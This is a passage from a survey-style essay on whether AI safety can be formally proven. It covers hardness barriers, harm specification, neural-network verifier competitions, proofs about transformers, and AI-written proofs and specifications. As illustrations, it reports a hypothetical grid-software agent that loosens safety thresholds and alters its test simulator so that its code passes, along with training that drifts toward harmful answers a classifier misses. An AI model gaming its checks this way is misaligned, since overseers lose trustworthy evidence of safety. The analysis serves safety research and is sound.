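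The preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) claims to prove two independent barriers. (This is a different paper from the one on weighted automata by Agarwal and colleagues.) It starts with an alignment objective A\*, a function that scores every system between 0 and 1, and a system counts as aligned if its score is high enough. Agarwal asks for a sound and complete verifier that runs in polynomial time.

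The "semantic barrier" is that a sound and complete verifier can't be fast. This follows from NP-completeness for ReLU networks and from Rice's theorem for idealised transformers with unlimited memory. Agarwal accepts that only the ReLU result applies to deployed language models. The "statistical barrier" is that a sound and fast verifier can't be complete, because it can test only a limited number of inputs. Logically, the two barriers are equivalent, since both mean that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast.

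The argument for the statistical barrier has a gap. Like the earlier argument about black-box verifiers, it relies on two systems that differ only on untested inputs. But under Agarwal's own definition, the verifier receives the system itself. In Agarwal's example, the system outputs 1 if its input is greater than a threshold θ, and it is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that can read θ can therefore check whether the system is aligned without testing it on any inputs.

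This gap also undermines the claim that the barriers are independent. Agarwal says that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP could be solved quickly. But a program could then quickly decide from a ReLU network's weights whether a bad output was reachable, without running the network on any inputs.

Agarwal also tests whether a verifier can prove that the output of a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units stays at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. The verifier, a fast and sound one that passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer, certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. This shows only that this verifier gives loose bounds, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theory. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at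 most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an ordinary computer could settle the question exactly almost at once.

Agarwal's proofs assume that A\* is already mathematically defined, so neither barrier is about specification. Agarwal does say that ensuring a verified region covers the inputs a system will receive in use may be harder than the verification itself, but the theorems don't support or refute that judgement about validation.

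### A proof that harm can't be specified?

Young (2025) argues directly that both obstacles exist. Young says that checking whether a system has understood its instructions is NP-complete, and that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. The paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, is a three-page summary of ongoing work in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

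The proof of the computational claim appears in a preprint, *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025). Young considers a set of ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each, and a list of rules about which meanings can go together. The question is whether some choice of meanings obeys every rule. In one example, "helpful" means either giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Honest" means either avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. The rules are:

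- if "helpful" means giving users what they request, "privacy" can't mean not recording conversations;
- if "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving users' best interests.

Of the eight possible combinations, five obey both rules. The general problem is 3-SAT with terms in place of variables, meanings in place of true and false, and rules in place of clauses. It is therefore NP-complete, as Young says. But the terms, meanings and rules are all given in advance, and solving the problem shows only whether a consistent interpretation exists, not which of the five the developer intended or whether the system follows it.

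The example is also an easy case. Each rule connects only two terms, and computers can solve such problems quickly even with thousands of terms. A worst-case result doesn't establish Young's suggestion that a system which responds quickly can't have done a complete check. Twenty terms have about a million combinations, which a computer can try in a moment.

The claim about harm uses information theory. Let O say whether an answer causes harm, and let R be the specification's verdict. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O in bits, and the mutual information I(O;R) measures how much of it R removes:

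$$I(O;R) = H(O) - H(O \mid R).$$

Young claims that I(O;R) is strictly less than H(O) whenever O is uncertain and external to the specification. Young bases this on the data processing inequality, under which processing a signal can't add information about its source. But this inequality gives only I(O;R) ≤ H(O). The two sides are equal if R leaves no uncertainty about O, so to get the strict inequality Young must assume that R always leaves some, which is the conclusion Young wants to prove.

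The ibuprofen example shows that equality is possible. Suppose that 1% of readers have an ulcer, and that the advice harms exactly those readers. Then H(O) is about 0.08 bits. A rule that uses only the text gives every reader the same verdict, so it removes none of the uncertainty. A rule that also uses accurate medical records removes all 0.08 bits. The inequality therefore doesn't support Young's conclusion about general assistants. That conclusion could well be true anyway, because real records are never perfect and people may disagree about what counts as harm.

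Even an incomplete specification can support a proof of safety. A rule that blocks every answer prevents all harm from answers, yet it would score 0 on Young's proposed measure of alignment, I(O;R)/H(O), because it has no mutual information with harm. A rule that allows all the harmful answers and blocks the rest would score 1, because it has the maximum mutual information with harm.

An earlier preprint, *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025), calls complete specification "fundamentally impossible" when harm is defined outside the specification. This claim has the same weakness if "outside" means only that the concept exists independently of the specification. A legal speed limit, for example, exists independently of a car's software, but the software can copy the number exactly.

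A stronger theorem about specification comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that fully understands its environment and maximises a proxy for what its designer wants, and they ask how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. Their lower bound, in bits, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\, D(v \,\|\, q).$$

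Here p reflects how likely a capable agent is to be able to bring about any particular outcome, v is the lowest acceptable performance, and q is roughly the performance from pursuing an arbitrary goal. D measures the difference between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and q. The bound grows as individual outcomes become harder to reach, because the proxy then has to identify a larger number of acceptable alternatives.

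If, for illustration, v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p is one in a billion, then D ≈ 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot to write by hand but far less than the text used to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger requirements, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

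Unlike the hardness theorems, this result limits how much computing power can help with the specification, because calculation cannot supply missing facts about people's preferences. Its main theorem assumes, unrealistically, that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also treat groups of outcomes with equal value, but leave more general kinds of similarity to future work. They do not show that every safe specification is long. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and a rule requiring the agent to do nothing would be short. The difficulty is in specifying an agent that is both safe and very capable.

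### How the property changes the cost

The other version of the view starts from the fact that developers can choose what to prove. Großmann's list of complexity results, together with the earlier result on robustness, suggests how much this choice can matter:

| Question | System | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer stay the same near one input? | ReLU network | coNP-complete |
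| Does every run satisfy a temporal-logic formula? | Finite-state system | PSPACE-complete |
| Does any text, of any length, get a "yes"? | Hard-attention transformer | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Does the program ever perform a forbidden action? | Program with unlimited memory | Undecidable |

Temporal logic describes how events are ordered in time. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", a developer could require that every shutdown request leads to a stop:

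$$G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{stop}).$$

A standard way to check such a formula is to build a machine that recognises violations, then search for a run that both the machine and the system allow. For a formula of length k, the machine may need about 2ᵏ states. If the system has 1,000 states, a formula of length 10 leads to at most about a million combinations of states, but one of length 60 could lead to about 10²¹. Checking only that the system never enters a given bad state requires visiting each of the 1,000 states at most once. So verifying the same system can require much more computation when the property is written in a richer language.

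The table mixes this effect with another, because both the questions and the systems change from row to row. It also doesn't rank practical difficulty. Engineers can check many temporal properties of a small controller, but they can't check even local robustness for a frontier model. Still, a small change in the question can matter a lot, as the step limit did for the looped networks that Bournez and colleagues studied.

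The same choice affects specification. Consider three rules for a medical chatbot:

1. It never outputs the word "ibuprofen".
2. It never recommends ibuprofen after a user has mentioned an ulcer.
3. It never recommends ibuprofen to anyone with an ulcer.

A simple filter can enforce rule 1, but it also blocks warnings against the drug and misses brand names. Rule 2 is closer to what the developer wants, but people can mention an ulcer in countless ways, so "mentioned" needs a definition, and the verifier has to connect the advice to the rest of the conversation. Rule 3 requires a world model that includes ulcers the user doesn't know about. As the rule gets closer to preventing harm, it becomes harder both to formalize and to check. If the developer returns to rule 1 to make the check easy, the proof leaves out most of the original safety problem.

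This trade is only a tendency. Local robustness takes a lot of computation to verify, yet proving it gives little assurance against harm. A rule that the chatbot must refuse every question about drugs could be easy to enforce and prevent a lot of harm, but it would make the chatbot much less useful. So a developer can sometimes reduce both obstacles by making the system less useful.

### Replacing "harmful" with a classifier

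A learned specification seems to avoid the choice between a simple formula and a meaningful one. The developer trains a classifier h to read a prompt and an answer and return a harm score between 0 and 1. With the chatbot's random choices switched off, M(x) is its answer to prompt x. The property to prove is now

$$\forall x \in P:\ h(x, M(x)) \le t,$$

where P is the set of permitted prompts and t is the highest acceptable score.

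The proof has to cover two networks. To write a 200-token answer, M runs 200 times, and then h reads the result. Either network can make the problem hard by itself. The claim becomes property (b) if h only checks for a forbidden string, and it becomes a question about h alone if M repeats the prompt.

Checking the networks separately may not help. Suppose that x is the highest safe dose for a patient, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that M recommends exactly that dose, so M(x) = x. Let h measure how far the recommended dose y exceeds the safe one:

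$$h(x, y) = \max(0,\ y - x).$$

The score is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only that x and y both lie between 0 and 1 has to allow for x = 0 and y = 1, which gives a score of 1. It can't prove that the score stays below 0.5, because it has lost the connection between the prompt and the answer. Tracking such connections through two large networks is a big part of the computation.

To conclude from a successful proof that the chatbot is harmless, the developer also needs

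$$\forall x \in P:\ \mathrm{Harmful}(x, M(x)) \Rightarrow h(x, M(x)) > t.$$

In other words, h must catch every harmful answer that M would give. This requirement still uses "Harmful", the term that h was supposed to replace. People can label examples and measure how often h is wrong on them, but those labels don't cover every prompt. Agarwal notes that a proxy score can be quick to apply and pass every system that meets the proxy's own standard, yet still pass systems that violate the real objective. A proof about h shows that a system meets the proxy's standard, but not that it meets the real objective.

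Training can widen the gap. Suppose that h misses one in every thousand harmful answers, and that training favours harmful answers that users like, as long as they pass h. If training tries ten independent harmful answers, the chance that at least one passes h is about 1%. If it tries 5,000, the chance is over 99%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

The same can happen when a developer retrains M on the failures that a verifier finds. Retraining can lower the score by making M's answers safer or by leading M to give harmful answers that h does not detect. The process stops when the proof succeeds, which can happen with the second kind of answer even if the verifier is sound.

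Evidence for this pattern comes from training without proofs. Großmann cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a learned reward at first improved performance on a more trusted measure and then reduced it. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, optimising a proxy weakly enough can improve on the starting point even if the proxy carries little information.

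*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a gap between the specified and the intended objective is dangerous only if optimising the specified objective can select behaviour that violates the intended requirements. If all of h's mistakes are false alarms, optimising against it may make the chatbot less useful but won't produce harmful answers. The developer would still have to show that h makes only that kind of mistake.

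A larger classifier might make fewer mistakes, but the verifier would then have to analyse a larger network. The classifier may also need to check more than one answer at a time. Großmann cites work by Glukhov and colleagues showing that individually safe responses can be combined to reveal harmful information. A classifier that processes a whole conversation could detect this, but the proof would have to cover every possible conversation. With N possible messages per turn, three turns allow N³ sequences of user messages.

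Whether this trade prevents a ranking depends on what the developer wants to prove. Once M, h and t are fixed, the claim about their scores has a complete formula, so if it is true, computation is the only possible obstacle to proving it. Both obstacles still apply to proving that the chatbot is harmless.

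## How far proof gets when the property is easy to state

If specification were the only serious obstacle, verifiers would succeed wherever people already agree on the formula to prove. Researchers have tried for about a decade to prove such formulas about neural networks, and their results show how much difficulty remains after someone has written the specification.

### Aircraft-collision networks

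The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace a much larger lookup table. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues (whose hardness proof Sälzer and Lange later repaired) checked ten properties of these networks with a verifier called Reluplex. One property says that the system must never answer "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. If B is the box of inputs that describe this situation, the formula is

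$$\forall x \in B:\ N_{\text{clear}}(x) > \min_i N_i(x).$$

Nobody disputes what this property means or whether it is desirable. Later work checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winning tool needed about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware explains part of the speedup, but the algorithms have also improved a great deal.

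The verifiers proved 139 of the claims and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter were false, even though they were easy to write and sounded reasonable.

### What the competition measures

Most of the leading verifiers start by computing bounds. They take the range of each input and work out, layer by layer, what range each unit's output can have. Suppose we want to prove that

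$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) \le 1 \quad \text{for } -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound is y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. The second term is always 0 on the right half, and the first term is always 0 on the left half, so y ≤ 1 on both halves, which proves the claim.

A unit that is either always active or always inactive within the allowed region needs no split. Each of the other units may double the number of cases. This is the exponential growth from the hardness results, but good bounds often eliminate most cases early.

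The annual competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams, while 13 tools took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 regular track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Average time limits ranged from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes per problem, on a machine with a single graphics processor. Its results vary a lot between benchmarks:

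| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
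| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The largest network, VGG16, is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. But the claims concern small changes to single photographs, and some allow only one pixel to change. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many inputs can vary, how far, and how many units may switch on or off as a result.

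The networks in the second row of the table encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, in much the same way as the hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100 instances, so encoding an NP-complete problem doesn't by itself make a network too hard to verify.

The percentages aren't success rates for ordinary networks, because tool developers propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones belong in the regular track. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also excludes images for which a simple method already gave a proof, so its remaining problems are harder than average.

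A test behind another 2026 benchmark avoids this selection. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier left only 5% of the 60,000 problems undecided overall, but 14% for one of the wider networks.

Kaulen had trained these classifiers to be provably robust, which made them less accurate. The wider network labels 85% of its small test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers get well over 90% right. The verifier could prove for only 60% of the images that the label was both correct and stable when every colour value can change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a similar network are 58% correct and 35% proven.

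Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, a programming agent that wrote most of the code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, almost as many as the winner, and had similar trouble with the vision transformers, where it settled 111 of 200. AI agents can evidently help people build a good verifier quickly, but this one had mostly the same limits as existing verifiers.

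### Transformers

The vision transformers are the networks in the table most relevant to language models, and their designers had already made them easier to verify. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and use a simpler operation in place of the usual normalisation. They classify only about 60% of images correctly. The property is local robustness to changes of at most 1 step out of 255 in each colour value.

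Even so, the winner proved only 123 of the 200 claims, partly because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. If a verifier records only that two numbers lie between −1 and 1, it has to allow for any product from −1 to 1. If the two numbers are the same, their product can't be negative, but the verifier has no record that they are the same.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. These claims may be correct, but nobody has confirmed them. The benchmark's designers had removed every image for which a search found a counterexample, so a false claim of proof would be hard to expose. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The rules penalise a false proof only if somebody produces a valid counterexample, and they don't require any tool to supply a certificate. Ladner and colleagues describe such certificates as a longer-term goal.

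Numerical errors cause further doubt. In a benchmark with 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least one problem, yet neither received a penalty. The rules give full points for a counterexample that misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001, but don't let such a counterexample overturn another tool's proof.

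Researchers have proved weaker claims about larger transformers. In a 2025 paper that Agarwal and colleagues cite, Newhouse and colleagues trained language models with a guaranteed limit L on how fast the output can change, called a Lipschitz bound:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here f(x) lists the scores of all possible next tokens. Suppose that distances are Euclidean and that the top token leads every other token by m. The lead over any one token can shrink by at most √2 times the change in f, so the top token can't change as long as

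$$\|x - x'\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

This proves property (a) for one output token with almost no computation. A model with 145 million parameters and L below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When Newhouse and colleagues relaxed the constraint until their model matched the ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. With a lead of m = 1, the proof then covers only changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁶⁴, which are too small to be useful. The smallest valid bound may be far lower, since this one multiplies worst cases across layers.

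Another kind of proof already works for GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which produces a proof of about 101 kilobytes in under 25 seconds. The proof shows that a given output came from running the model on a given input. This is useful to a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, but it doesn't show what the model does with any other input.

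Companies don't publish the sizes of most frontier models, but Moonshot AI reports one trillion parameters for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025. That is about 7,000 times the size of VGG16 or Newhouse and colleagues' model, and about 13 million times the size of the vision transformers.

These ratios depend heavily on what counts as a non-trivial property. In the 18 cases where Feng and Stiller ran all 4,096 prompts and found no leak, the run amounts to a proof that a model with 8 or 32 billion parameters does not leak on those prompts under those exact running conditions. The same check on a trillion-parameter model would take more computation, but only in proportion to the computation needed to run the model.

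### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A proof can cover many inputs together if it is based on how the network computes its answers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained transformers with one layer and one attention head to output the largest of several numbers. In the main case, the network read four numbers from 0 to 63, and they set out to prove a lower bound on the fraction of all such sequences that it answers correctly.

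There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows by a factor of 64 with each number added to the sequence.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. Let $w_t$ be the positive weight on number t, and let $v_t[j]$ be how strongly t supports the answer j. The correct answer m beats j if

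$$\sum_t w_t\,\big(v_t[m] - v_t[j]\big) > 0,$$

where the sum runs over the numbers in the sequence. Instead of checking each sequence, a proof can group sequences by their largest number, their second-largest number and the last number, which determines the weights. For each group it uses the most harmful values that the remaining numbers could have. If m still wins, every sequence in the group is correct. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, groups. Sequences in a group that fails the test don't count towards the guaranteed accuracy, even if the network answers most of them correctly.

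Gross and colleagues produced 102 proof strategies and tested them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy. Among proofs of the same length, those that described the network's mechanism more faithfully guaranteed higher accuracy.

To shorten the proofs further, they replaced the network's matrices with simpler ones and bounded the difference. The main difficulty they identified was that errors without any structure build up. Suppose a simplification leaves out 100 terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01 in no particular pattern. Their sum is typically about 0.1, because most of them cancel. But a proof that doesn't account for each term individually has to allow for a sum of 1, and the excess can grow from one step to the next, so a nearly correct description of a network can still give a poor guarantee.

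Later work has extended the method to other small networks. Yip and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers on a clock face, and aimed to bound its ReLU layer in time proportional to the number of parameters. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each unit contributing one rectangle under a curve. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that compose two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The paper's proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks.

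These are proofs about trained networks, and they cover every possible input. But in each case, researchers already knew what the network was supposed to compute and then worked out in detail how it did so. Nobody knows either of these things about a chatbot. The gains over exhaustive testing have also been modest so far, although they should increase for longer inputs.

### Weighted automata

Agarwal and colleagues' 2026 proposal, to translate transformers into weighted automata, aims at language models directly. Such an automaton processes a text by multiplying one fixed matrix per token:

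$$f(w_1 \dots w_n) = \nu^{\top} M_{w_1} \cdots M_{w_n} \tau.$$

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the first of the translation's two steps is exact for a one-layer transformer. For a fixed last token, attention is a weighted average, so a machine can compute it exactly by reading the text once and keeping running totals of the numerator and denominator.

The second step, from that machine to an automaton, is only approximate in general. For example, an attention head might weight all tokens equally and output the fraction of them that are "a". If a text begins with one "a" and i − 1 copies of "b", and continues with j more copies of "b", the output is 1/(i + j). These values form a table with a row for each i and a column for each j. The same kind of table for an automaton with r states has rank at most r, but the head's table has full rank however large we make it. So no finite automaton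 reproduces even this simple head on texts of every length.

An approximation can still be very good for short texts, and Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on its error. A safety proof would have to account for that error. If the automaton gives a forbidden text a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the error could be as large as 10⁻⁶, we learn only that the real probability is at most about 10⁻⁶.

Their algorithm is also far too slow for a realistic vocabulary. For the table with 2.5 billion rows and columns mentioned earlier, the main step takes roughly (2.5 × 10⁹)³, or 1.6 × 10²⁸, operations. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 500 years. They suggest random sampling and other shortcuts to reduce the number of operations, but haven't tested their weighted automata method on any real transformer.

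### Why so much work is about robustness

Most of this evidence concerns local robustness, which makes it difficult to use for ranking the two obstacles. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) complain that the field still centres on robustness, and explain that full specifications for images or text are often impractical or even impossible to write, whereas local robustness always has a clear definition. If researchers chose their problems partly because they could state them, the evidence reflects the specification problem as well as the computational one.

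Part of the trouble was the language in which users had to write their formulas. Until 2026, the competition's standard language, VNN-LIB, could describe only one run of one network, which excluded some useful properties. Bollig mentions fairness, in the sense that a network ignores sensitive features when it assigns credit or jobs. Formally, N(x) = N(x′) for every two applicants x and x′ who differ only in such a feature. The formula is short, but it refers to two runs of the network.

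Engineers can often get round such limits. Alberti and colleagues give an example in which two networks must agree to within 0.125 on all inputs between 0 and 1:

$$\forall x \in [0,1]^5:\ |N_1(x) - N_2(x)| \le 0.125.$$

The CAISAR platform builds a single larger network that computes the difference. Existing verifiers can then check it with an ordinary bound on one output.

The 2026 competition introduced a more expressive version of VNN-LIB, which allows several networks and nonlinear formulas. Four benchmarks, with 200 problems in total, were available only in the new version. By the competition's scoring, α,β-CROWN settled all 200, with 80 proofs and 120 counterexamples. For those problems, the old language had been a bigger obstacle than the computation. But creating a notation for formulas that people already had in mind is a much smaller problem than defining harm.

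The safeNLP benchmark is closely related to the problem of harmful advice and shows how both obstacles can affect a result. Its two tiny networks, with about 4,000 parameters each, classify sentences. One dataset covers medical queries to chatbots, and the other covers users asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers generated variations of each sentence, used a separate language model to turn each variation into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier had to prove that the tiny network gives every point in the box the same label.

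The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The computation was easy because the networks were so small. The designers got a problem that verifiers can solve by replacing "dangerous query" with boxes around examples and leaving out the large language model that produces the networks' input numbers, so the proofs don't cover that model. A box may leave out a rewording that nobody thought of. It may also contain points that match no sentence, so some of the counterexamples may be harmless. People labelled the training data, so there was no formula for medical risk either.

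The concentration on robustness therefore limits what we can learn from the record. Nobody has proved a chatbot harmless, but that is no evidence about computation, because nobody has had the right formula to check. The results for vision transformers are much better evidence. Their property was fully specified, so the specification can't explain why the winner left 77 of the 200 claims undecided, even after developers had tuned their tools for that property over several years.

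### From small networks to frontier models

When the formula is settled, current verifiers can verify networks with a few inputs, and much larger networks if the inputs may vary only slightly. They often fail to verify small transformers within a couple of minutes. None of these results comes close to proving property (b) for a frontier model over all prompts.

Anything beyond that is extrapolation. Verifiers went from handling 13,000 parameters in 2017 to 138 million, a factor of about 10,000, partly because the properties chosen were ones that stay easy to verify in a large network. Another such increase would reach a trillion parameters, but property (b) doesn't restrict the prompts in a way that would keep verification easy.

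A developer could use a million times more computation than 100 seconds on one graphics processor, which would be about 28,000 hours on such a processor. This might well settle many of the remaining vision-transformer problems. In the worst case, however, each additional split doubles the work, so a million times more computation would allow only about 20 more splits, since a million is about 2²⁰. Nobody knows how close a trained frontier model would come to that worst case, because nobody has published an attempt at this scale.

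Pessimists also extrapolate when they conclude from the failures on small transformers that large ones can't be verified. Nobody had designed those small transformers to be easy to verify. A network trained together with its certificate might be easier, as the classifiers with provable robustness are, though they lose accuracy. For existing frontier models, the computation required would probably prevent any published method from proving (a) over a useful range of changes or (b) over all prompts.

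## What remains when proofs become cheap

The proofs about neural networks took a lot of computation even though nobody disputed the formulas. In mathematics and ordinary software, AI systems can now write many machine-checked proofs that used to need an expert, so those fields allow a different test. If specification is the harder obstacle to remove, mistakes in proven code should become rare as proofs get easier to produce, while mistakes in the specifications remain.

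### How well AI systems write proofs

In mathematics, people often write the statement and leave the proof to a machine. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. An olympiad problem takes only a few lines to state, and mathematicians can usually agree whether a translation is faithful, so nearly all the difficulty was in the proof.

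Results for software are good but uneven. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that a system called DafnyPro produced correct proofs for 86% of a benchmark in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. That was 16 percentage points more than the previous best.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFMBench*, tested open-weight models on 630 programs in the language C. Each program contains an assertion, a claim that should be true whenever execution reaches a certain line. The model has to add annotations that allow a verifier called Frama-C to prove the assertion. The hardest annotations to get right were loop invariants, which are statements that stay true after every pass through a loop. For example, if a loop adds up the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the total after k passes is

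$$s_k = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}.$$

The invariant is that the total after k passes of the loop is k(k + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when k and the total are both 0. If it is true after k passes, the next pass adds k + 1, which makes the total (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, so it is still true. A verifier given the invariant can check these two steps, which together prove the formula for any number of passes.

With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 30% of the older programs and 5% of those collected in 2025 in a single direct attempt. When Xu and colleagues put it in a pipeline that returned the verifier's error messages to it over five rounds, it solved 79% and 57.5% respectively. Proofs suit trial and error well because a failed attempt does no harm and the verifier can confirm a successful one.

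### The sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose that a developer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers x into increasing order. The developer gives an AI system this specification for the output y:

$$\forall i < j:\ y_i \le y_j.$$

The AI system delivers a program that returns an empty list for every input, together with a proof. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the formula is true. The proof is valid, and any sound checker will accept it. A human programmer would probably not submit such a program, but an automated search might if it stops at the first program with a valid proof, because this is one of the shortest such programs.

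The developer could add that y must be as long as x. A program that turns [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0] would still pass. Requiring that x and y contain the same values rules out the zeros, but then the program may turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 1, 2]. What the developer needs is that every value v occurs equally often in both lists:

$$\forall v:\ \mathrm{count}(v, y) = \mathrm{count}(v, x).$$

For numbers, this completes the specification, because only one ordered list contains the right values the right number of times. For other data, it may not. If a hospital sorts patients by urgency, the specification allows the program to put a later arrival ahead of an equally urgent patient. Whether that is a mistake depends on the hospital's rules.

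A prover can help to find such gaps. The developer could ask it to show that no input has two acceptable outputs:

$$\forall x, y, y':\ S(x, y) \land S(x, y') \Rightarrow y = y'.$$

The first specification fails this test, since it accepts both [] and [1, 2] as outputs for [2, 1]. But a specification that requires decreasing order passes the test and is still wrong. A good specification for a route planner may also allow several equally short routes, so failing the test doesn't show that something is missing.

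A proof checker alone cannot establish that a specification matches what the developer wanted. Suppose one developer wants a list sorted in increasing order and another wants decreasing order, but the second makes a mistake and both submit the formula for increasing order with the same proof. The checker receives identical files, so it must give both the same verdict, although only the first developer's specification is right. Any test of a specification therefore needs separate evidence of what the developer wanted.

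### Three ways to mark a specification

Researchers who test AI-written specifications have used reference formulas, examples and fixed assertions as that evidence.

CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark by Thakur and colleagues, uses reference formulas. The model writes a specification S in Lean from a description of a programming task. It then has to prove that S is equivalent to a hidden specification S\* written by people:

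$$\forall x, y:\ S(x, y) \iff S^*(x, y).$$

The model must also write a program and prove that it is correct. This test is strict enough that none of the faulty sorting specifications would pass. But a model can write a perfect specification and still fail because it can't prove it equivalent to the reference, and the reference may contain a mistake. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 0.621% for the whole task, or one problem out of 161. With a score this low, the benchmark can hardly distinguish a model that writes bad specifications from one that writes good specifications and bad proofs.

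Yang and colleagues therefore used examples. They took 164 programming tasks from HumanEval, a standard collection, and gave each model the task's description and a working Python program. The model had to write a specification in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. In one task, "sort_third", the program sorts the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on and leaves the others alone, so it turns [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2] into [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5].

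They then tested each specification on correct pairs of inputs and outputs, an average of 756 per task. For each pair, another model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, tried to prove that the specification accepts it. They also tested the specification on ten wrong outputs per task, produced by Python programs with a deliberately altered operation. If Gemini could prove that the specification accepts any of them, the specification failed.

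The human-written specification for sort_third requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Without this requirement, the specification would accept [0, 6, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0], much as the zeros were acceptable in the sorting example. Testing against the ten wrong outputs reveals the omission only if one of them breaks this requirement and no other. If all ten are out of order, the faulty specification still rejects them and passes the test.

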